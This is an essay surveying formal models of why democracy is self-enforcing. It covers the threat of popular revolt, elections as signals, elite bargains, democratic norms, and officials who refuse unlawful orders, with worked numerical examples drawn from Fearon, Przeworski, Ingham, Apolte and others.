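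In principle, the pensioner could raise the alarm by protesting alone. Her neighbours would take this as evidence that the ruler had broken the bargain and would join her, because each would fear losing the collective reputation by staying at home. The ruler would then have to treat every citizen well. But this works only if the whole country notices and believes one person's protest. If outsiders can see a protest only when at least two people take part, the ruler can again cheat people one at a time, and no peaceful equilibrium gives citizens anything. Millions of unorganised individuals then can't raise the alarm, but a few large organisations still can, because the country would notice a strike by a whole union.

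An election solves this problem by combining what each citizen knows. Citizens vote for the ruler if they have received the agreed share and against him otherwise, so the count shows everyone how many people he has cheated. They then need to rebel only if the ruler fails to hold the election or stays in office after losing it, and everyone can see when either happens. The pensioner no longer has to persuade the country that her payment is missing, because she can vote against the ruler, and the agreed rule determines whether enough people have done the same to remove him.

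The voting rule can require the ruler to leave unless the vote for him is unanimous, or it can let him stay with a majority. With nine groups and majority rule, he could give 18 each to five groups, chosen at random each period, and nothing to the other four. He would still pay out 90 each period, and each group would still receive 10 on average. Fearon describes the voting rule as a social construct, since it has force only because citizens will act on it together.

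Elections in this model give the threat of revolt a trigger that everyone can recognise, but citizens must still be willing to revolt. The two conditions from the first model apply unchanged, so with a pie of 100, ten groups and a discount factor of 0.9, the groups defend elections only if protest costs each of them no more than 81. If the cost rose above that level, the ruler could cancel the next vote, even with the same electoral commission and constitution in place.

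### Bad luck and bad government

Citizens often can't tell whether the government is to blame for their troubles, because a harvest can fail or an export market collapse even under an honest ruler. Fearon's third model represents this with a single citizen, who could also be a party or other united group. The citizen can depose the ruler alone but loses c by doing so. He sees how well off he is but not what the ruler gave him. His welfare equals what the ruler gave with probability α, and otherwise bad luck reduces it to zero.

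Without elections, the citizen has to rebel whenever times are bad, because otherwise the ruler could steal every year and blame bad luck. Suppose the pie is 100, the discount factor is 0.9, bad luck strikes in one year out of five, and a rebellion costs 20. The ruler will give at most 100 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 72, because even an honest ruler has a one in five chance each year of losing office, which makes honesty less rewarding. The citizen receives 72 in four years out of five and loses 20 to a rebellion in the fifth, so he averages 57.6 less 4, or 53.6, a year.

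Now suppose the citizen can say "leave" or "stay" before deciding whether to rebel. He says "leave" in bad years, and the ruler goes because he expects a rebellion if he stays. Rulers lose office as often as before, some through no fault of their own, but the rebellions stop and the citizen's average rises to 57.6. A large population can't announce its choice like this without ballots and a count, so in a real country the citizens must also be ready to rebel if the ruler refuses to organise a fair vote.

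The vote also makes the threat credible at a higher cost of rebellion. The citizen in this example would be willing to rebel at a cost of up to about 185 without a vote, and up to about 518 with one. Without a vote, future rulers don't know whether he had a reason to rebel, so not rebelling doesn't damage his standing with them. But if he votes a ruler out and then lets that ruler stay, every future ruler knows that his votes can be ignored. He therefore has more to lose by backing down, which makes him willing to rebel at a higher cost. On this account, people who would never rebel over a bad economy might still rebel over a stolen election.

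One weakness in this account is that a defeated ruler gets nothing whether he leaves quietly or is thrown out by a rebellion, so he has no strict reason to leave quietly. Fearon notes that one could add a punishment for rulers who refuse. The version of his paper published in 2011 considers a harder case, in which the ruling faction controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. The winners could promise to pay the faction off, but that promise may not be credible once the faction has given up power. Fearon finds that democracy can still be self-enforcing if the losers have a good enough chance of winning a later election, although voters then have less control over their governments. So where a ruler might win a fight, the threat of revolt may not be enough without ordinary competition between parties.

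### When does an election result bring people out?

Citizens can easily recognise a cancelled election, but it is harder for them to act when an incumbent narrowly loses and stays, because each has to guess how many others dislike him enough to protest. Little and colleagues study that guess in a model where the election only provides information and no law binds the incumbent. He sees the result, estimates how many people will protest if he stays, and leaves if the number is too high.

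Citizens in the model differ in how they feel about the ruler, and those who detest him get some satisfaction from protesting, whoever else is there. Everyone who protests bears a fixed burden, such as lost wages or standing in the cold, and faces a danger that falls as the crowd grows. The model covers only people who might plausibly protest, since crowds seldom include more than a small part of a country. Even the highest estimates of attendance at the Russian protests of 2011 and 2012, up to 300,000 people, amount to less than 1 per cent of the population.

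Suppose there are 100 citizens. Ten will protest whatever happens, 40 never will, and 50 moderates will join if they expect at least 50 others to be there. If the moderates expect one another to stay at home, 10 people protest. If they expect one another to come, 60 do. Suppose also that the incumbent would leave office rather than face more than 30 protesters. Whether he leaves then depends on which turnout everyone expects, and a legal rule can settle that. Suppose the moderates all understand that they will protest if a leader with less than half the vote refuses to go, and stay at home if he has won. The incumbent then obeys the 50 per cent rule because he expects 60 protesters if he breaks it, and the moderates don't have to protest.

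The legal rule can settle the matter only because both outcomes are possible. Little and colleagues show that only one outcome may be possible if the election result is a poor guide to the incumbent's popularity. Citizens then rely more on their own feelings and can't be sure what others know. Those who detest the incumbent protest regardless, which makes protest a little safer for people who dislike him slightly less. They join too, and this continues until the remaining citizens would rather stay at home. The size of the protest depends on how much people dislike him and how dangerous it is to protest. A poor result may still force him out, but the level of support he needs to stay in office need not be 50 per cent or any other figure set by law.

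Little and colleagues use this to explain why some defeated incumbents leave at once and others leave only after protests. George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Nicolas Sarkozy in 2012 lost clearly and left at once. Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia first claimed to have won, and left only after people protested in the streets. In the model, an incumbent who is certain of massive protest has no reason to wait for it, while one who is unsure will often stay to see how many people turn out. This would explain why revolts occur where the rules are weak and seem absent where they are strong. It doesn't establish that Bush or Sarkozy were thinking about protest. Both could expect their parties to govern again, and they may have thought it wrong to stay.

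Polarisation can also weaken the rule. In the January 2013 draft of their paper, Little and colleagues find that obedience to electoral rules is possible when elections are very informative and citizens are not too polarised. If instead 45 of the 100 citizens always protested, 45 never did, and only 10 were moderates, the crowd would be either 45 or 55. An incumbent who would leave rather than face 30 protesters would have to go even if he had won, and one who could withstand 60 could stay even if he had lost. Such a country would have more people who always protest than in the first example, but the size of its protests would depend little on whether anyone had broken the rules.

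Losing incumbents sometimes refuse to leave office, even in old democracies. *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests* describes President Trump's refusal to concede the 2020 American election as perhaps the most egregious example, and lists protest among the pressures that made defeated leaders elsewhere step down. Following Fearon, the paper argues that the prospect of such protest is an important reason incumbents obey electoral rules.

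### Rulers who avoid the trigger

The theory is weakest against a ruler who never cancels an election or openly defies a result. Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential "Achilles' Heel" of his solution. A ruler may prosecute one opposition leader, have friends buy a television station, fill the electoral commission with supporters and add fake votes in a few districts. Each step is too small to serve as a signal for citizens to rebel. In 2006 Fearon already saw this as a common path from democracy to dictatorship, and cited Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example.

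Rulers can weaken democracy in small steps because such steps leave citizens unsure whether others would join them in protest. A journalist who loses her job or a candidate kept off the ballot knows why, but most people notice nothing, and those who do notice can't tell how many others have. Elections are supposed to show everyone how many people oppose the ruler. When the count is in doubt, citizens disagree about whether the ruler has lost, and each again has to wonder whether anyone else would turn out to protest.

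Trusted observers can provide some of the missing information. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, international monitors visited polling stations more or less at random. Fearon cites research by Susan Hyde in which the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less of the first-round vote at the stations they visited. In *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Marinov and Hyde (2014) argue that in countries where democracy is not yet institutionalised, credible observers help citizens coordinate against a regime that has cheated and discredit protests by sore losers. But observers can make matters worse if there are many of them and they disagree, because citizens then have no single verdict to act on.

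Domestic organisations may do something similar. Fearon's 2011 version of the theory includes organisations that can observe and announce how discontented the public is. Without fair elections, an incumbent in this setting may have to provide public services and still face an occasional damaging rebellion, so he may prefer to commit himself to fair elections. This gives a ruler who could get away with subtle fraud a reason to avoid it, but the reason again depends on people being able to rebel once they know how many others are unhappy.

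Sometimes citizens all see what a ruler has done but disagree about whether it was legitimate. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, accepts that the threat of mass resistance helps to keep incumbents within the rules. He argues that a politician could weaken that threat without breaking any rules, by taking actions that are permitted but that many citizens doubt are permitted. Some people protest and others don't. The protesters can't tell whether those who stayed at home honestly thought the action was lawful or support the government whatever it does.

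Suppose a citizen is 90 per cent sure that people in the next town would defend the rules against any party, and thinks that otherwise they are partisans who would never oppose this government. The government takes a legally doubtful step and the town does nothing. Partisans would certainly do nothing, but people who would defend the rules might also do nothing, say with a 50 per cent chance, because they judged the step lawful. The citizen's confidence should therefore fall to about 82 per cent. If the town judges each new case afresh and still does nothing, it should fall to 69 per cent after a second doubtful step and 53 per cent after a third. If the government then cancels an election, the citizen thinks it barely more likely than not that the neighbours would resist. The neighbours may be as committed to democracy as ever, and may have the same doubts about the citizen.

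This gives politicians who want to preserve democracy a reason to avoid doubtful actions, and aspiring autocrats a reason to look for them. But restraint can protect citizens' trust in one another while weakening democracy in some other way, so Ingham does not conclude that democrats should always hold back. He calls this tradeoff the "Democrat's Dilemma".

Rulers who fear the response to a flagrant breach would probably prefer small steps, but they might also move slowly to avoid trouble with judges, foreign lenders or their own parties. The frequency of gradual erosion therefore does not show whether the threat of revolt works. The models imply that a threat triggered by cancelled elections and openly ignored defeats gives much less protection to the things that make an election worth winning, such as a free press, an honest electoral commission and an opposition that can campaign. A government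 could remove those one by one while its citizens remained willing to revolt if it abolished the vote.

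## Could rival parties and elites sustain democracy without the masses?

In 1991, Adam Przeworski proposed that parties accept defeat because they may win later. He wanted to explain how democracy could last even among politicians who have no attachment to it. A party that accepts defeat spends a few years out of power, while a party that fights may destroy much of what it wants to control and still lose. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, an article for general readers, quotes his view that democracy is consolidated when "no one can imagine acting outside the democratic institutions". In this account, citizens have to vote, but the rival parties make each other follow the rules.

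### Ballots or force

Fearon restates the theory with two parties, one for the rich and one for the poor. They can hold elections and respect the results, or either can try to seize power permanently. Let p be the rich party's chance of winning an election, q its chance of winning a fight, and a the share of the country's wealth that a fight would destroy. If controlling the government is worth 100 a term, the rich party can expect 100p a term from elections and 100(1 − a)q from fighting. It therefore prefers elections if p is at least (1 − a)q. The poor party compares its own chances, 1 − p and 1 − q, in the same way, which puts an upper limit on p. Both parties prefer elections if

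(1 − a)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − a)q + a.

Suppose a fight would destroy 30 per cent of the wealth. If the parties are equally strong, each can expect 35 a term from fighting, so both accept elections as long as the rich party wins between 35 and 65 per cent of them. If the rich party instead controls the army and would win a fight 95 times in 100, it can expect 66.5 a term from fighting, so it accepts elections only if it wins at least 66.5 per cent of them. The poor party can expect only 3.5 from fighting, so it would accept losing up to 96.5 per cent of elections.

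| Rich party's chance of winning a fight | Wealth a fight destroys | Rich party's chance of winning elections that both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35% to 65% |
| 95% | 30% | 66.5% to 96.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% to 55% |
| 95% | 10% | 85.5% to 95.5% |

The more destructive a fight would be, the wider the range of election results that both parties would accept. If fighting destroyed nothing, democracy would survive only when each party's chance of winning elections equaled its chance of winning a war.

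These figures are averages over many terms, but a party is most tempted to fight just after a defeat. Suppose again that two equally strong parties have even chances of winning each election. If the winner takes all 100, a loser who accepts the result gets nothing this term and an average of 50 a term later, while a loser who fights gets an average of 35 a term starting now. The loser should accept only if income next term is worth at least 70 per cent as much to it as income now. If the winner can take only 60, the loser gets 40 immediately and does better by accepting, however impatient it is. Limits on what winners can take therefore help persuade losers to accept defeat.

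A real chance of winning the next election also gives losing parties a reason to accept defeat. In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. That fits the theory, although such a party is also well placed to end democracy from within. Where a majority expects to win every election, it may have to offer the minority something else. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* models new democracies in which the majority tries to avoid a costly civil war by making its promises to the minority believable.

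### Whose strength is it?

Nobody in this theory revolts to defend the rules, but the leaders' bargain still depends on who would win a fight, which may depend on the public. If the party of the poor is strong because generals sympathise with it, its own voters could be helpless and the party of the rich would still prefer elections. But if its strength comes from supporters who would strike, march or take up arms, the bargain depends on mass power, even though only the leaders seem to take part in it.

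Suppose the parties start out equally strong, and each wins half the elections. Then the poor party's supporters lose the means to fight, and the rich party's chance of winning by force rises from 50 to 95 per cent. Winning half the elections is still worth 50 a term to the rich party, but it could now expect 66.5 from fighting. If the supporters' resistance would also have done most of the damage, a fight might now destroy only 10 per cent of the wealth instead of 30, and the rich party could expect 85.5. The bargain breaks down even though voters still support the same parties and the constitution is unchanged.

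Instead of fighting, the rich party could also redraw districts or exclude opponents until it wins nine elections in ten. The poor party would accept even that, because it can now expect only 4.5 a term from fighting. Elections would continue, but the poor party's voters would have much less influence than before. Under Przeworski's theory, a shift in the balance of force can therefore hollow out democracy as well as cause it to break down openly.

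In his 1999 essay, Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles", because the number of votes for each side forecasts who would win a war if everyone is equally strong or equally well armed. The losers learn that they would probably be beaten if they rebelled, and the winners learn how many people might resist if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Przeworski cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who thought that societies had adopted majority rule to give authority to those who already had the force.

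Przeworski concedes that votes stop forecasting who would win a fight once war is fought by professionals with advanced equipment, because a party with 60 per cent of the vote may then have little chance against one with 40 per cent and the army. He argues that votes still show what people care about, and therefore who would mutiny and over what, which dictators need a secret police to find out. But a ruler has reason to act on this information only if a mutiny could hurt him. If he knew that 70 per cent of the country wanted him gone but could do nothing about it, that knowledge alone would give him no reason to leave. This part of Przeworski's argument is close to the threat view, even though his theory began with parties waiting for their turn in office.

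### Conservatives who learned to win

A rich minority may also accept democracy because it finds it can win elections. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues this in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), a history centred on Britain and Germany. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's Conservatives built up local associations, employed professional agents and drew supporters from every class through the Primrose League, a social organisation founded in 1883. Ziblatt argues that this party machinery let the old elite defend its interests under a broad suffrage, which gave it less reason to resist democracy.

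German conservatives had a weaker party organisation and relied more on local notables, outside pressure groups and an unequal voting system in Prussia. They had more to fear from fair elections. After the First World War the main conservative party failed to control its radicals, and in 1928 the press owner Alfred Hugenberg took over the party. He joined Hitler's first cabinet in 1933.

A strong party organisation raises the rich party's chance of winning elections into the range that satisfies Przeworski's condition. If the rich would win a fight 80 per cent of the time and fighting destroys 30 per cent of the wealth, they will accept democracy only if they can win at least 56 per cent of elections. In Ziblatt's account, the elite depends on the masses for party members and voters but does not have to fear them.

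British Conservatives were less reliable supporters of democracy when they stopped winning elections. In 1912, after three elections in a row had failed to return them to office, their leader Andrew Bonar Law openly backed Ulster's resistance to Irish Home Rule while opponents of the policy prepared to fight it. Przeworski's theory suggests that a party will behave this way when it doubts it will govern again soon.

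The comparison between Britain and Germany can't isolate the effect of party organisation. The German army answered to the emperor, while British governments depended on Parliament, so German conservatives may have had a better chance of prevailing by force. British conservatives may also have worked harder to win votes because they couldn't easily govern without them. And their readiness to compete for workers' votes doesn't show how they thought workers would react to losing the right to vote.

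### Too much to lose

An elite that expects to lose elections may still accept the results if it would lose too much in a failed attempt to overthrow democracy. Przeworski (2005) applies this argument to rich countries in *Democracy as an equilibrium*. In his model, parties propose how much income to redistribute, see the election result, and then either comply or fight for a dictatorship. He concludes that parties in developed countries have too much to lose by fighting, so a rich democracy can redistribute more than a poor one without provoking an attempt to overthrow it.

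In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, Przeworski (2004) explains why wealth should matter. Capitalists would pay less tax under a friendly dictatorship, but to get one they need the army, and the army may turn against them. If it does, they lose their property, and a factory owner may end up as an engineer in his former factory. Przeworski assumes that former owners enjoy their income less because they now have to work for it.

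The invented figures below illustrate this reasoning. A rich person has twice the average income under democracy, and would have three times the average after a successful coup but only the average after a failed one. Satisfaction is the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. After a failed coup, satisfaction is 20 per cent lower because the former owner has to work. There is a 70 per cent chance that the army backs the rich.

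| Satisfaction of a rich person | Average income $2,000 | Average income $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 1.39 | 3.69 |
| After a successful coup | 1.79 | 4.09 |
| After a failed coup | 0.55 | 2.40 |
| Expected result of attempting a coup | 1.42 | 3.59 |

The rich gain about 0.41 from a successful coup in either country. They lose 0.83 from a failed one in the poor country and 1.29 in the rich country, so they attempt a coup only in the poor country. This difference comes entirely from the assumption about work. If former owners enjoyed their income in full, they would lose 0.69 from a failed coup in either country, and a coup would be worth attempting in both. Przeworski warns that this assumption is crucial.

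Fearon objects to a similar assumption in the 2005 paper, that without elections everyone suffers physical insecurity and so enjoys income less. If this means that only elected rulers can commit not to abuse people, he writes, then the explanation is about holding rulers to account. Taken literally, the model explains democracy by assuming that people prefer it.

This deterrent comes from doubt about the army, not from the threat of mass revolt. In the example, the rich in the poor country would attempt a coup if they thought the army was more than 67 per cent likely to support them, compared with 76 per cent in the rich country. Wealth raises the threshold, but an elite certain of the army's support would attempt a coup at any level of income. The doubt may reflect the public's strength, if officers hesitate because they expect resistance, or it may come entirely from the officers' own ambitions.

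Those ambitions can turn an elite against dictatorship. Przeworski notes that in the mid-1970s parts of Brazil's business class felt threatened by the military's plans for the state and began to view democracy much more favourably than they had in 1964, the year of the coup. Workers in rich countries also have reasons for restraint. They could lose a comfortable living in a failed revolution, and their future jobs and wages depend on investment that confiscation or very high taxes would discourage. If workers moderate their demands as a result, the rich have less to gain from a coup.

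Other versions of the argument do not rely on the former owner's dislike of work. Boix and Stokes, in *Endogenous Democratization*, describe one in which, in rich countries, recovery from the destruction of a fight is slower and winning all of the national income instead of part of it adds less to anyone's welfare. They add that the theory must also explain why wealth would protect an existing democracy without making dictatorships more likely to become democratic. Carreras, in *Dictatorship in Times of Democracy*, argues that rich elites prefer democracy because it protects their property, and that the arrangement breaks down when less productive industries try to live off the state instead of investing. The Social Science Research Council essay *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* calls existing explanations of why democracy survives in rich countries "mainly speculative".

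### Why not toss a coin?

Fearon makes the more basic objection that a coin toss could replace the elections in Przeworski's theory. A coin would even work better, because the groups could weight it to match their military strength. If the rich party would win a fight 95 per cent of the time and a fight would destroy 30 per cent of the wealth, evenly contested elections would fail, but a coin that gave the rich party power four times out of five would satisfy both sides. If the groups disliked risk and could divide the benefits of office, they would do better still to let one group govern permanently and pay the others a fixed share, with the others threatening to fight if it stopped paying.

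Przeworski answers that no contract can cover everything a government might have to decide. Whoever governed permanently would settle all the unforeseen questions, and could use that power to weaken the other groups until they could no longer enforce their share. A group that expects this will insist on taking turns. Fearon accepts that taking turns might then make sense, but replies that elections, with campaigns in which millions of people judge the government's record, are "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they are only a randomising device.

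*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, by the economists Chris Bidner, Patrick Francois and Francesco Trebbi, gives a different answer. In their model, citizens pose no threat, but voters still serve a purpose that choosing the winner by coin toss could not.

The model has a leader and one rival inside the regime, the insider. The leader can share patronage, such as money and jobs, but not his prestige and personal power. After seeing what he has received, the insider decides whether to attempt a coup. If the coup succeeds, the leader dies and the insider takes his place. If it fails, the insider dies. If there is no coup, the country votes, and the leader decides whether to respect the result.

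An election helps when the leader can't afford to buy the insider off. Suppose the insider would need benefits worth 40 a year to give up a coup, and the leader has only 30 to share. A chance of winning office peacefully could make up the missing 10. If the leader had oil revenue and could share 60, he could pay the 40 and stay in power. Bidner and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why countries with large natural resources are more likely to remain autocracies, and why a fall in resource revenue may lead to competitive elections.

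It is harder to explain why a leader who loses an election would leave office. The insider could attempt a coup, but he might die in it, so the leader can stay and offer to hold another election next time. If a coin toss decided who governed, the next toss would be as fair as the one the leader ignored, so the insider would accept the offer rather than risk his life. The leader, expecting this, would ignore any toss he lost.

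Voters change this because they remember when a leader refuses to leave office. They get little from either candidate and are normally indifferent between them. But a few leaders are tyrants who will never give up power, and a leader who refuses to go seems more likely to be one, so voters then prefer the other candidate. The leader can no longer offer the old arrangement, since he would expect to lose the next election too, and the insider has less reason to hold back from a coup. In the 2014 version of *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, a leader who defies the voters never wins their support again and has to rule under the constant threat of a coup, so leaving office can be the better choice.

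Bidner and colleagues think that Przeworski's later models overlook the possibility of renegotiation. In those models, a leader complies because refusing would make him a dictator and leave him worse off. But dictatorship need not be permanent. If both sides are worse off under it, they have a reason to return to elections after a breach, so the prospect of dictatorship does little to deter one.

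### What kind of democracy would this be?

The argument requires insiders who can mount a coup with a reasonable chance of success. The May 2015 version of *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* assumes that they have the same opportunities for a coup in a democracy as in an autocracy. That may be realistic where politicians have their own soldiers or close ties to the officer corps, but an opposition leader in an old parliamentary democracy usually has neither. If nobody in the elite can credibly attempt a coup, the theory does not explain why a defeated government would leave office.

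Bidner and colleagues seek to explain minimalist democracies rather than countries like these. Minimalist democracies hold competitive elections but have few of the other things that give citizens influence, such as civil liberties, a free press and firm limits on the executive. Their examples include Kenya, Nigeria and Honduras. They cite Cabo Verde in 1991 and Taiwan in 1996 as transitions that elites carried out without much popular pressure, but accept that popular revolt can also matter, as it did in the Arab Spring of 2011.

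The difference in scope also limits their objection to theories of popular enforcement. They ask why a public strong enough to make rulers respect elections would not also demand the rule of law and decent public services. This is a good question about minimalist democracies, but citizens of established democracies generally have both. A theory in which the public is powerless does not explain why governments in those countries provide them.

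Minimalist democracies also seem less durable. In the post-1945 data that Bidner and colleagues use, a minimalist democracy had a 92 per cent chance of still being one a year later. The average spell lasted 9 years, compared with 24 for democracies in which ordinary people could regularly influence policy. Some spells were still under way when the data ended, so these averages understate how long each type lasts. When a minimalist democracy did change, it was about twice as likely to stop being a democracy as to become a fuller one.

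This difference doesn't prove that popular power makes democracy last, because the two groups of countries also differ in wealth and in how well their courts and parties work. But it is a reason not to assume that an established democracy would remain as secure if its citizens lost their power. Evenly matched elites might go on competing for votes and handing over office, but they would have much less reason to give voters anything in return.

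## Can norms and institutions hold if no one could punish a breach?

In the models so far, rulers obey the rules because they would lose too much by breaking them. Most people who have lived in an old democracy would describe its politicians differently. A prime minister who loses an election leaves office and probably never considers refusing. On the normative view, people who have practised democratic politics for long enough follow its rules out of belief or habit, and would mostly continue to do so even if nobody could punish a breach.

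### How a grudging compromise becomes a habit

In a 1970 article, which appeared in Chinese as *民主转型* (2023), the political scientist Dankwart Rustow gave a classic account of how this happens. He thought democracies begin with a compromise nobody much likes. In 1907 Sweden's parties agreed on universal suffrage with proportional representation. Conservatives would have preferred to keep a voting system that favoured the rich, while liberals and socialists wanted majority rule undiluted by proportional representation. The conservatives gave way partly because they feared that further resistance would lead to a worse outcome.

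Habituation comes next. People who have to live with a disappointing decision often talk themselves into liking it, which psychologists explain as a way to reduce "cognitive dissonance". Sincere democrats then have an advantage when voters choose between parties and when parties choose their leaders. Within about twenty years, the Swedish conservatives who had merely put up with democracy had retired or died, and convinced democrats had replaced them. Every dispute the parties settled under the new rules also gave them a reason to trust those rules to settle the next one. Between the wars, the Social Democrats dropped their demand to nationalise industry, and the conservatives accepted the welfare state.

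If Rustow is right, the fear that helped to create a democracy can fade without harm, because the parties' leaders now support democracy without being threatened. But competition selects such leaders only while respecting the rules is the way to win office. If breaking the rules became a safe way to stay in office, competition might begin to favour politicians willing to break them. Sweden's example suggests that a party can replace a generation of leaders in about twenty years. Convinced democrats would slow this change, but they could not stop it if their parties no longer chose them as leaders.

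Turkey was Rustow's other main example. President İsmet İnönü introduced multiparty politics in 1945 out of a sense of duty, and his rival Adnan Menderes saw it as a way to advance his own ambitions, but younger leaders in both their parties embraced democracy more fully. Menderes's government still slid back into authoritarian methods, and the army overthrew it in 1960. Rustow believed that by 1965 the country had resumed its democratic experiment on a safer footing. But the army took power again in 1980, and *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders* (Apolte 2022) counts Turkey among the democracies that elected leaders later turned into autocracies. Turkey never had the long unbroken run of an established democracy, so it is weak evidence about Sweden, but it is a reason not to assume that one generation's commitment to democracy will last.

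### Three reasons to obey

Linz and Stepan call a democracy consolidated when it has become "the only game in town". In their 1996 essay *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, this requires that a majority believe in democratic procedures, that no significant group seriously try to overthrow the system, and that everyone in politics be used to the idea that breaking the rules is likely to be "both ineffective and costly". People often cite this account for the normative view, but it includes an expectation of punishment. Larry Diamond similarly requires all significant parties, interest groups and movements to regard democracy as the only viable framework for governing. They might do so because they believe in democracy or because they expect any alternative to fail.

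Suppose a government has narrowly lost an election, and the prime minister asks a colleague to sign an order annulling the vote in a few districts. The colleague may refuse because he thinks it wrong, even if nobody would ever find out. He may fear the disapproval of his friends and fellow ministers. Or he may expect crowds to fill the streets, or judges and police to ignore the order. Only this expectation of resistance can depend on citizens' capacity to revolt, and even then he may expect the resistance to come from officials.

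Fear of disgrace can deter a politician from breaching a norm without any threat of force, but only if his peers still find the breach disgraceful. If his whole party believes the other side is about to ruin the country, his friends may be ashamed of him for refusing to take part.

Nobody knows how many politicians would keep the rules out of conviction alone. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, *Trump as a Symptom as Much as a Cause*, the political scientist Steven Levitsky guesses that perhaps 10 per cent are authoritarian at heart, others would behave democratically in any circumstances, and the great majority are pragmatic. If a country drew ten leaders at random from such politicians, it would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one authoritarian. Leaders' conviction is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason some democracies have lasted a century.

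Conviction among officials below the leader could do more to prevent a takeover. If a takeover needs ten officials to cooperate, and each has a one in five chance of being someone who would never agree, the chance that all ten are willing is about 11 per cent. This assumes that the leader can't choose the ten.

### Restraint in using legal powers

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that written rules need the support of two norms. Mutual toleration means that rival parties accept each other as legitimate contenders for power. Institutional forbearance means that politicians avoid actions that are legal but plainly against the spirit of the law. When toleration is lost, forbearance tends to weaken too, because a party that sees its opponents as a mortal danger has little reason to hold back. One of their examples is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings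 on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Since 1866, the Senate had let presidents fill every Supreme Court vacancy they tried to fill before their successor was elected.

Ingham argues that this explanation can become circular. The British monarch may legally appoint anyone as prime minister, but by convention must choose a member of Parliament who commands a majority in the House of Commons. If the monarch ignored the convention and nobody objected, Britain would no longer be a democracy. Respect for the convention is part of what it means for British democracy to survive, so it can't also cause that survival. Ingham compares treating it as a cause to saying that a divorce would cause a marriage to collapse. The same problem arises whenever someone cites politicians' good behaviour as the reason they behave well.

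He therefore defines forbearance as holding back from actions that are legitimate but not generally known to be. Citizens can judge this without knowing constitutional law, by watching how others react. When Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, virtually no elected Republican claimed that doing so violated the constitution, so ordinary voters could safely assume it didn't. But when the Senate refused to consider Garland's nomination, people disagreed about whether it had broken a rule.

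Ingham argues that forbearance matters because disputes over dubious manoeuvres erode citizens' trust that others would join them in resisting a real breach. On this account, the norm protects the threat of revolt rather than replacing it. If citizens could no longer resist, politicians would lose this reason for restraint, although a dubious manoeuvre might still lose them votes. Ingham presents the theory as a conjecture and suggests survey experiments to test it.

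Restraint can also protect people who deserve to face charges. Ingham imagines a prosecutor who has to decide whether to charge a candidate for trying to intimidate an election official. A charge may convince the candidate's supporters that the government is persecuting its opponents, while letting the matter drop may encourage the next candidate to try the same thing. Either choice could weaken democracy without breaking a democratic rule.

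Citizens can also revolt against a breach that never happened. The people who stormed the American Capitol on 6 January 2021 hadn't seen the votes counted, and many believed politicians and broadcasters who said the election was stolen. Ingham points out that the theory of self-enforcing democracy predicts resistance from anyone who believes this. A population able and willing to revolt may therefore threaten a fair result as well as defend one.

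### Would a bargain survive a shift in power?

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls wrote that a democracy based only on self-interest "cannot be stable", because it depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. He called such an arrangement a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty between two hostile states, each of which will pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. He thought a democracy might begin this way, but that if its institutions worked well for long enough, citizens would come to accept their principles as just, and their loyalty would no longer depend on which group was stronger.

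*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, a 2021 article, uses models of self-enforcing democracy to challenge this. A party that wins an election gains power through the democratic bargain itself, unlike a state that grows stronger, whose new power comes from outside its treaties. Citizens who accept the bargain expect to be in office at some times and out of it at others, so an ordinary change of government gives nobody a new reason to break it. Self-interest can lead them to behave much as principled citizens would, as when the groups in Weingast's game defend each other's rights.

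This answer is good when only the officeholders change, but less convincing when one group becomes much better able to win a fight. In the article, citizens keep every party within the rules by being ready to resist any party that breaks them. If citizens lost the ability to resist, something outside the bargain would have changed the balance of power, as happens between two states, and Rawls's comparison with a treaty would apply after all. A democracy whose citizens could not revolt would then need either enough people who keep the rules on principle or someone else to punish those who don't.

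### Officials who refuse

Officials could punish a breach by refusing unlawful orders. Courts depend on officials too, because judgments take effect only if civil servants, police and soldiers carry them out. A ruler can usually replace one person who refuses, but not hundreds at once, so officials face a coordination problem much like the one citizens face.

Apolte models this problem with an elected leader who openly breaks the constitution. Key officials, such as judges and the commanders of the police and army, each decide whether to follow him without seeing what the others choose. If too few follow, the leader loses office and the officials who followed him may lose their posts. If enough follow, the public can still try to stop him through a vote or mass protest, and the takeover is complete if that fails.

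An official who agrees to take part may still fail to deliver. His subordinates may quietly obstruct the order because they think it wrong, or because they can't tell what it will cost them. Let ε be the reliability of each official in this sense, and m the number of officials the leader needs. In the model, the chance that the plan takes effect is εᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. Let π be the chance that an official keeps his post after joining a failed attempt, and σ the chance that the leader survives the public's response. If office under democracy is worth 1, officials will consider joining only if office after the takeover is worth more than

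(1 − (1 − εᵐ)π) / (εᵐσ).

The leader must also expect to gain, but in the examples below that condition is easier to meet. Suppose each official is 90 per cent reliable and has an even chance of keeping his post if the takeover fails. Suppose also that a public able to resist would stop three takeovers in four, and a powerless public none.

| Officials the leader needs | Reward each would require if the public can resist | Reward each would require if the public is powerless |
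|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 4.6 |

When the public becomes powerless, the reward that officials require falls by three quarters, however many of them the leader needs. But a leader who needs 20 officials and faces a powerless public must offer each about as much as a leader who needs three and faces a public that usually wins. So in this model, having many independent officials can make up for the public's lost ability to revolt. How safe the state would be depends on what the leader can offer, and a leader who controls a rich economy may be able to offer 4.6 times the value of an ordinary post.

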